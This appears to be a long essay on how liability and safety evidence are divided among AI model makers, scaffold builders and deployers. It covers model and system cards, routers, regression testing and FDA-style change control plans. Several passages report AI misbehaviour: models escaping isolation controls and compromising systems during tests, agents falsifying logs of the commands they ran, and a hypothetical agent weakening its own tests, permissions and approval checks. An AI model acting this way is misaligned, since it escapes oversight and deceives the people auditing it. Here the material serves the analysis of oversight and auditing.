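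Contracts can also limit how much one company can recover from another. Suppose B owes the patient €900,000 because A's model was defective, but B's contract caps A's liability at one year's fees, or €200,000. B would bear the other €700,000. The cap doesn't bind the patient, because under the Directive, manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that naming a downstream company as the owner of a system shouldn't by itself make it responsible for layers it can't control.

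Fugu was not available in the EU or the wider European Economic Area at launch. Sakana AI said this was because it was still working to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and not because of the AI Act. It didn't publish the details, but one likely difficulty is that a company processing personal data for a customer generally needs the customer's authorisation before passing the data to another processor, and Fugu might send one request to Anthropic and the next to Google. Sakana AI lets users of plain Fugu exclude particular models for privacy or compliance reasons. This would help a hospital, but the system it used would then differ from the one tested for the published scores.

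### Should the maker or the assembler answer?

The law described so far spreads responsibility over several companies. Some people would prefer to concentrate it.

One candidate is A, the model's maker. A knows how it trained the model, which tests the model failed and what its other customers have reported. It can fix a weakness once for thousands of products. It is also usually the richest company in the chain, which matters because someone who sues B will recover little if B goes bankrupt. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, and it counts companies that adapt a model for a particular use as deployers.

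However, A knows a lot about its model and almost nothing about B's product. In Gringras's map-reduce experiments, a scaffold could lower one model's safety score while raising another's, so A couldn't have predicted the effect of B's controller from its own results. If A had to pay for every harm anyway, it might refuse to sell to hospitals or insist on approving every scaffold. Large companies could probably afford that approval process more easily than small ones. If A releases its model's weights openly, it can't monitor what people build or recall the weights.

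The case for holding B, the assembler, responsible is that it chose the combination. It selected A's model, decided which information to pass on, and rewarded the controller for unedited signatures. B was also the only party in the chain that could have run the finished system on a thousand old records before selling it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that if capability belongs to the system, the duty to assess it can't rest with the model's provider alone. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, similarly want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, where interactions between agents create new risks.

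The weakness of this position is that B has no access to A's weights or training data, and a rare fault in the model might never appear in a thousand records. If A were free of responsibility, it would have less reason to look for such faults or tell B about them. There may also be more than one assembler, since B combined the model, controller and database, and the hospital then added a template and a prescribing tool.

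Sharing duties among the parties avoids the main problem with assigning them all to one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that putting the whole burden on any one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) supports rules that trace an action along the chain of parties involved and give each the share of responsibility it can bear, but argues that the rules should also reach the people whose judgments shaped the model.

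One objection to making every company responsible is that each may leave the checking to the others. Suppose companies A and B can each add a check that catches 90% of dangerous letters. If both do, and the checks fail independently, only 1% get through. But if each relies on the other to check, all of them get through. Dividing the cost afterwards can also take years of litigation, which favours the company with the most lawyers.

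Shared duties therefore work best when they are specific. A could be required to disclose known failures, announce changes to the model and keep old versions available for investigations. B could be required to test the whole system after every retraining and make sure clinical warnings reach the letter. C would announce changes to its database, and the hospital would tell B before connecting new tools. Each company could then be at fault only for failing at its own task.

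The patient still needs one company to claim from without first proving which company failed. B is the best choice because it sold the finished product, can test the combination, and can price the risk into its contracts. If A's model is defective, B should be able to recover the money from A, which is a good reason to distrust contracts that cap A's liability at a year's fees. The Product Liability Directive is fairly close to this arrangement, but it also lets the patient sue A directly.

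None of this works well if the assembler doesn't sell anything. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* considers people who combine an open-weight model with a scaffold to carry out cyberattacks. They aren't the model's provider and may not deploy a system in the Act's sense, so the Act has no clear category for them. Criminal law can punish them after an attack, if the police can find them. Before the attack, the model's maker may be the only party a regulator can reach, and it has to test before releasing the weights.

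## What can a model card still tell its reader, and for how long?

A hospital choosing a product usually has only what the companies have published. For Company B's product, that may be Company A's model card from March and a few benchmark scores.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, short documents to accompany trained models. Their two examples were a network that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. tairc's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* lists what they wanted a card to contain: the model's version, intended and out-of-scope uses, test data, results for relevant groups of people, and known limitations. The card was meant to stop people from using a model for something its developer hadn't tested. A smile detector takes a photograph and returns a label, so testing the model is nearly the same as testing the product.

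Many cards never contained that much information. tairc cites a 2024 study of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in which developers were least likely to fill in the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact.

System cards followed because models became parts of larger products. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. The paper credits Meta with formalising system cards, on the grounds that risk arises in the whole system. Meta has published 22 of them, including explanations of how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for long documents about new models and their safety tests. There is no standard format, so readers have to work out what "the system" means in each card.

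### GPT-5 and its router

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a product in which a fast model answers most questions, a reasoning model handles harder ones, and a router chooses between them. Smaller versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct, none of which measures safety.

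OpenAI organises the card's evaluations by model, concentrating on gpt-5-thinking (the reasoning model) and gpt-5-main (the fast one), with results for the others in an appendix. A developer who calls gpt-5-thinking through the API bypasses the router, so the results for that model apply fairly directly, whereas a ChatGPT user gets whichever model the router picks.

The failure rates of the two models aren't enough to calculate the failure rate of the product. Suppose that out of 1,000 risky requests, the fast model would handle 40 badly and the reasoning model a different 10. Suppose also that the router sends 800 of the requests to the fast model and 200 to the reasoning model.

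| How the router assigns the requests | Bad answers |
|---|---|
| At random | About 34 |
| Each model gets the requests it handles badly | 50 |
| Each model gets only requests it handles well | 0 |

All three rows fit the same two published rates and the same division of traffic. Only a test with the router switched on would distinguish them, and its result would start to go out of date immediately because OpenAI kept training the router. OpenAI planned to combine the models into one, which would allow a test of the model to cover the choice of how long to reason.

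### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) released one new language model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has more safeguards than Claude Mythos 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, classifiers check prompts to Fable 5 for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building frontier AI, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). If they find one, Fable 5 either refuses or passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, depending on a setting, and the user is told about any switch.

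A result for Fable 5 therefore describes the new model only where the classifiers don't intervene. If they flag a share f of the questions in a test, and Opus answers those, the score is

$$S_{\text{Fable}}=(1-f)\,S_{\text{new model, unflagged}}+f\,S_{\text{Opus, flagged}}$$

Suppose the classifiers flag 60% of a biology test, the new model would score 80% on every part of it, and Opus scores 50% on the flagged questions. Fable 5 scores 62% if it passes flagged questions to Opus, or 32% if it refuses them. Both figures are accurate for customers with the corresponding setting, but neither shows the 80% that someone could get by evading the classifiers. On a test that triggers no classifier, the model and the safeguarded product should score the same.

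Estimates of dangerous capability should therefore come from the model without these classifiers, and estimates of what an ordinary customer can obtain should come from Fable 5. This makes the labels on the results important, and Anthropic got some of them wrong. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that two days after release, the company changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. On 25 June, it changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. It also corrected its account of one benchmark, which described a grading change that it hadn't yet made in the published runs. These are small errors in a 319-page document, and Anthropic disclosed them, but anyone who saved the first edition still has the wrong labels.

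One of the safeguards changed too. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original card, in which Anthropic describes limiting Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as designing AI chips. The complaint, as the title indicates, was that users would not notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a web edition of the card, describes the replacement, which switches to an Opus model. A customer who tested Fable 5 on such requests in its first days might have got different results a week later, under the same product name.

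Twelve weeks after the release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described a new model, again in two configurations. The June card still applies to anyone who keeps using Fable 5, but it isn't evidence about 5.1.

### What Sakana AI has published about Fugu

The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* contains a table titled "Model Card". It consists of benchmark scores for the two Fugu products and three of their workers, with nothing about intended use, limitations or safety. The report doesn't list the rest of the worker pool.

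Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* gives two scores for a version specialised in cybersecurity: 86.9% on CyberGym, which tests the analysis of real software flaws, and 72.1% on CTI-REALM, which tests turning threat reports into detection rules. Sakana AI considers these scores comparable to those of GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Sakana AI's usage policy prohibits offensive misuse, and its staff review each application for access by hand. These measures restrict who can use Fugu-Cyber but don't show how it behaves when an approved user asks for an attack, or when a web page it reads contains hidden instructions.

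Neither document reports a safety test, nor does the product page, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*. The closest thing on that page is a security engineer's testimonial that Fugu stayed within the scope of an assessment and avoided destructive actions.

A customer who wanted to rely on the workers' own cards instead could read those for the three named models in the original Fugu. But Sakana AI keeps the routing secret, so the customer would face the same problem as with GPT-5's router, and also wouldn't know how the traffic is divided. The Fugu-Cyber announcement doesn't name any workers, so the customer wouldn't know which cards to read.

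The benchmark scores haven't lasted long either. The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable* reports gains of up to 7.9 points from the first update to Fugu Ultra. Version 2.0 followed, with training data up to 28 August 2026. Sakana AI says its pool excludes Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but that statement doesn't identify the models in the pool. When another company releases a frontier model, Sakana AI expects to take about two weeks to train and evaluate an updated Fugu. It notes on its code page that the results there date from June, and that it has kept updating the pool and retraining the controllers since.

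Few agent developers publish much about safety. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of public information about 30 prominent agents, found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card specific to the agent. Most of the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so for many products the most detailed safety evidence a buyer can find is about the underlying model in another developer's scaffold.

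### Which claims survive a new scaffold

Some of that evidence remains useful. If Company B takes A's model unchanged and puts it in a new scaffold, the typical claims in A's card fare differently:

| Claim in the model card | In a new scaffold | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and cutoff date | Still true | It describes how the weights came about |
| Architecture and version of the weights | Still true | The scaffold doesn't alter them |
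| Licence | Still true | It covers the same weights |
| The model can do a task | True with conditions | The user can recreate the tested scaffold and budget |
| Tendencies, such as flattery or bias | True with conditions | The scaffold preserves the request and adds no strong instructions of its own |
| The provider's filters block a type of request | True with conditions | Requests still pass through the filters in a recognisable form |
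| The model can't do a task | Needs a new test | A tool or another model may supply the missing step |
| Refusal rate | Needs a new test | The scaffold may select answers or workers that don't refuse |
| The model does better than a rival | Needs a new test | The order can reverse |
| End-to-end risk | Needs a new test | It depends on tools, permissions and people |

A model card's claims about training data, weights and the licence stay accurate when the scaffold changes because they don't depend on how the model is run, but they can still mislead. A model with a January cutoff can answer questions about June if the scaffold searches the web, so the cutoff doesn't limit how recent the system's information can be. If someone fine-tunes the model, the card no longer describes the weights they are using.

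A demonstrated ability is a lower bound on what the model can do in the best scaffold. If A's model fixed 60% of the software problems in a test, anyone with the same scaffold, settings and budget should get about 60% too. B's product may do worse, as GPT-5 did when Su and colleagues gave it more tools and other models to call. Buyers of B's product therefore need test results for the product itself, while someone worried about misuse can treat the 60% as a minimum.

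The opposite claim, that a model can't do something, is much more fragile. As in the earlier two-step example, another model may be good at the step that A's model gets wrong. A's negative result could be correct, and B's customers could still have a system that can do the task.

A model's tendencies sometimes carry over to a new scaffold. In Gringras's tests, average safety scores held up in a simple loop but fell when the scaffold split up the task. A low sycophancy result on a model card is a reason to expect low sycophancy in a similar scaffold, and running a small sample of questions in the new scaffold would be a sensible check.

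Agents' tendencies may be even more sensitive to the scaffold. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and some outside systems. The tests had run without the safeguards used in released products. OpenAI then built an evaluation of how readily its models attack systems outside their task. It reports that the measured tendency can fall by more than a factor of 100 when the models run with the production scaffold and system prompt. This is the developer's preliminary result from one evaluation, but if the effect is anywhere near that large, a published rate is of little use without a description of the scaffold.

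Filters that run on the provider's servers still apply when B calls the model through an API, which is an advantage over open weights. They may still fail if B's controller splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Refusals are less reliable because a scaffold can avoid or discard them, as the best-of-three workflow in Shao and colleagues' experiment apparently did.

Comparisons between models also need repeating when the scaffold changes. Claude Opus 4.6's large lead over Llama 4 in resisting the user's views almost disappeared when Gringras used a scaffold that split up the task. A's card can't give end-to-end risk, such as the chance that a patient receives a dangerous prescription, because that depends on C's database, the prescribing tool and how carefully the doctor reads.

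### A record of the scaffold

A buyer can apply these conditions only if the documents specify the scaffold. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record with eight components. The right-hand column shows what B and the hospital might write:

| Component | What it covers | Invented entry for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the system divides, orders and ends the work | Controller of 3 July; at most five model calls per letter |
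| Context and memory | What reaches the model and what lasts between sessions | Medicine list and pharmacist's notes; no memory across patients |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions are available | Lookups in C's database, June format |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | Hospital letter template, version 4 |
| Sandboxing | Technical limits on files, networks and programs | One patient's record; no web access |
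| Permission model | Which actions are automatic, need approval or are forbidden | A doctor must sign before the list goes to a pharmacy |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the output, and logs | Filter for other patients' details; log of every call |
| Runtime and lifecycle | Retries, time limits and saved progress | Two retries if the database doesn't respond, then stop |

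They kept a component only if it recurs across systems, can fail separately from the others, and can plausibly affect capability, safety, cost or how easily someone can audit the system. For instance, sandboxing and permissions both restrict an agent but fail in different ways. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete a file it had no permission to delete. If an agent has escaped the sandbox, a rule about asking for approval won't contain it. If a card mentions only "a security layer", the buyer can't tell which of these failures to worry about.

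The record also covers changes over time. For each release, the developer records what it ships and which parts may change. For each run, software records the starting configuration, any material changes, and the final configuration and outcome. A change is material if it affects one of the eight components, the choice of model, or the ability to track and undo changes. The entry for each material change includes the old and new values, who requested it, who authorised it and how long it applied.

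Records of changes matter most for agents that can edit their own scaffolds. In an example from Gertler and colleagues, an agent first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off the approval requirement for that tool. Each edit could look minor in isolation, but together they leave the agent with more power and weaker checks.

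An agent that can switch off an approval might also leave that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues therefore want software outside the agent's reach to write the entries, and auditors to compare them with an independent observation of the configuration. The July incident at OpenAI suggests that this precaution is necessary. Investigators found that agents had shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the ones that ran, and that about 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained small-scale falsifications.

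Companies may object that the record exposes trade secrets. Under the proposal, they can publish a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file changes) and show the file itself only to authorised auditors. Gertler and colleagues think leaderboards and large buyers are the most likely to insist on such records. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from coding agents, so the eight components may need revision for other kinds of agents.

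Trained scaffolds are also harder to audit than prompts. An auditor can use the hash of a prompt to find text that a person can read, but the hash of B's controller leads only to billions of numbers. The auditor can use it to prove that B retrained the controller in July, but not to learn that the new version omits pharmacists' warnings. For that, the record has to point to test results for exactly this version.

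Other proposals supply parts of that link. *AGENT-O* (2026), a format for describing healthcare agents, has separate entries for a model's role, its versioned specification and its deployment. B could list A's model as the writer of letters, along with its version and the server that runs it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose identification numbers for safety hazards, like those security researchers already use for software flaws. If "omits pharmacist's warning" had such a number, another hospital could use it to check whether its own version contained the repair.

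### Keeping the evidence current

A test result remains good evidence until somebody changes the system in a way that could affect it. That could take years for a downloaded model in a fixed scaffold, but at most a month for B's product if B retrains the controller monthly.

#### Fixed versions

The simplest way to extend that period is to stop the system from changing. WaveSpeedAI's *Fugu Ultra API Guide* (2026) explains that customers could request "fugu-ultra", which moves to new versions automatically, or "fugu-ultra-20260615", which stays with one release. A hospital should prefer a dated version, and A and B could both offer one.

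However, a dated name covers only what the supplier has agreed to hold constant. A controller may stay the same while the companies that supply its worker models update or withdraw them. Fable 5's safeguard for AI development changed without a new product name. A version that doesn't change also keeps its faults, so the hospital would still need a way to get repairs.

#### What should trigger a new test

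If the system has to change, the parties can agree in advance which changes call for which tests. A plan for the hospital might look like this:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The hospital rewords its template | Automatic checks on a fixed set of old records |
| C changes its database format | All drug-interaction cases, including some with the database offline |
| B retrains the controller | All automatic checks, on old and new records, and a review of sample letters by clinicians |
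| A updates the model or its filters | The same, and tests of refusals and bias |
| The hospital connects a new tool | A new end-to-end assessment |
| The system edits its own memory or instructions | A comparison of the records from the start and end of runs, and the automatic checks at fixed intervals |

Triggers work only if the companies tell each other about changes, because Company B can't respond to a new filter at Company A that it hasn't heard of. Running a few dozen fixed requests every night would catch some unannounced changes, but probably not one that affects few requests.

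#### Regression tests and limits

A regression test repeats old cases to check that a new version hasn't lost something the old one did correctly. B could keep 3,000 patient records with pharmacists' warnings and have every new controller write the letters. If no letter omits a warning, B can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, because a controller with a rate of 0.1% would pass by luck only about 5% of the time:

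$$(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx 0.05$$

This assumes that the records resemble future patients and that B didn't use them to train or select the controller. B would also have to replace some of the records regularly to avoid overfitting.

Comparing each version only with the one before isn't enough. Suppose B accepts any controller whose error rate is at most half a percentage point above its predecessor's. Twelve monthly updates could all pass and still leave the hospital with an error rate six points higher than when it bought the product. A limit agreed in advance, such as "no more than 0.1% of letters may omit a warning", prevents this gradual decline because it stays the same from year to year.

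A machine-readable document could hold such limits. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that accompanies an agent and lists what it may do, what it must refer to a person, and which measurements count as an automatic failure. The file also has fields for the policy's start and end dates. An ordinary system card could include such dates too, so that a hospital reading a March card in August would know whether the developer still stood by it.

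#### The precedent from medical devices

American regulators already use a combination of these methods. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the maker of a medical device to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, issued final guidance on such plans for AI software two years later. A plan has three parts:

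1. A description of the changes that the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol. If a new version fails its tests, the maker shouldn't release it under the plan. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover normally needs a new application. (The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider planned in advance.)

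For the hospital's product, B's plan could allow B to retrain the controller every month on recent letters. The protocol would require B to test each new controller on the 3,000 records, keep the old one if the new one exceeded the limit, and tell every hospital about the update. The assessment would cover combinations of changes, such as a new controller with C's new database format. The regulator would review the rules once instead of every controller.

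The precedent fits less well when B doesn't control the part that changes. B can write a protocol for its own retraining, but it can't promise how A will change the model. It would need a contract with A for dated versions and advance notice. A plan to add whichever frontier model comes out next would probably be too vague, because the FDA expects makers to describe specific, testable changes. Products like Fugu advertise this flexibility. Their developers could fix the list of workers for medical customers, or ask for a new review whenever the list changes.

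### Is all this testing affordable?

The obvious objection is the amount of work. Checking 3,000 letters at five minutes each would take a clinician 250 hours, and B would need to repeat this every month. Testing is harder still with a large pool of models. A controller that writes plans of up to five steps with three workers can assign them in 363 different sequences (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243). With ten workers there are 111,110. Small companies might give up on the market, and testing would delay the release of a version that repairs a dangerous fault.

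Software can do much of the work, however, by checking whether each pharmacist's warning appears in the letter. Clinicians can then read the letters it flags, plus a random hundred that take about eight hours. The automatic check will miss a warning that appears in a misleading form, and a hundred letters are too few to find rare errors, but the two together would have caught the controller that dropped the simvastatin warning.

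B can also test a sample of the letters the controller actually produces instead of every sequence of workers. It can add extra cases where a mistake would be most dangerous and forbid sequences it hasn't tested. A smaller pool of workers costs less to test, and B can weigh that saving against whatever a tenth worker adds to the score. Most of the expense is shared. If B sells to 200 hospitals, it runs the common tests once, and each hospital tests only its own template and connections.

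When a repair is urgent, B can return to the last version that passed, as long as A still offers the model that version used, or switch off the faulty function while the tests run. The possible need for an older model is another reason for B to insist on dated versions in its contract with A.

The objection is strongest for general products that change every few weeks and serve thousands of unrelated uses. Developers can't set limits in advance for all those uses, but they can still publish the date and version of each test, list the workers and report their safety results, which takes little extra work once they have run the tests. A hospital would then have to test its own use or choose a product that changes more slowly. B has a cheaper option than either of these, because it doesn't have to retrain the controller every month. If it retrained twice a year, it would pay for two rounds of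 tests instead of twelve.
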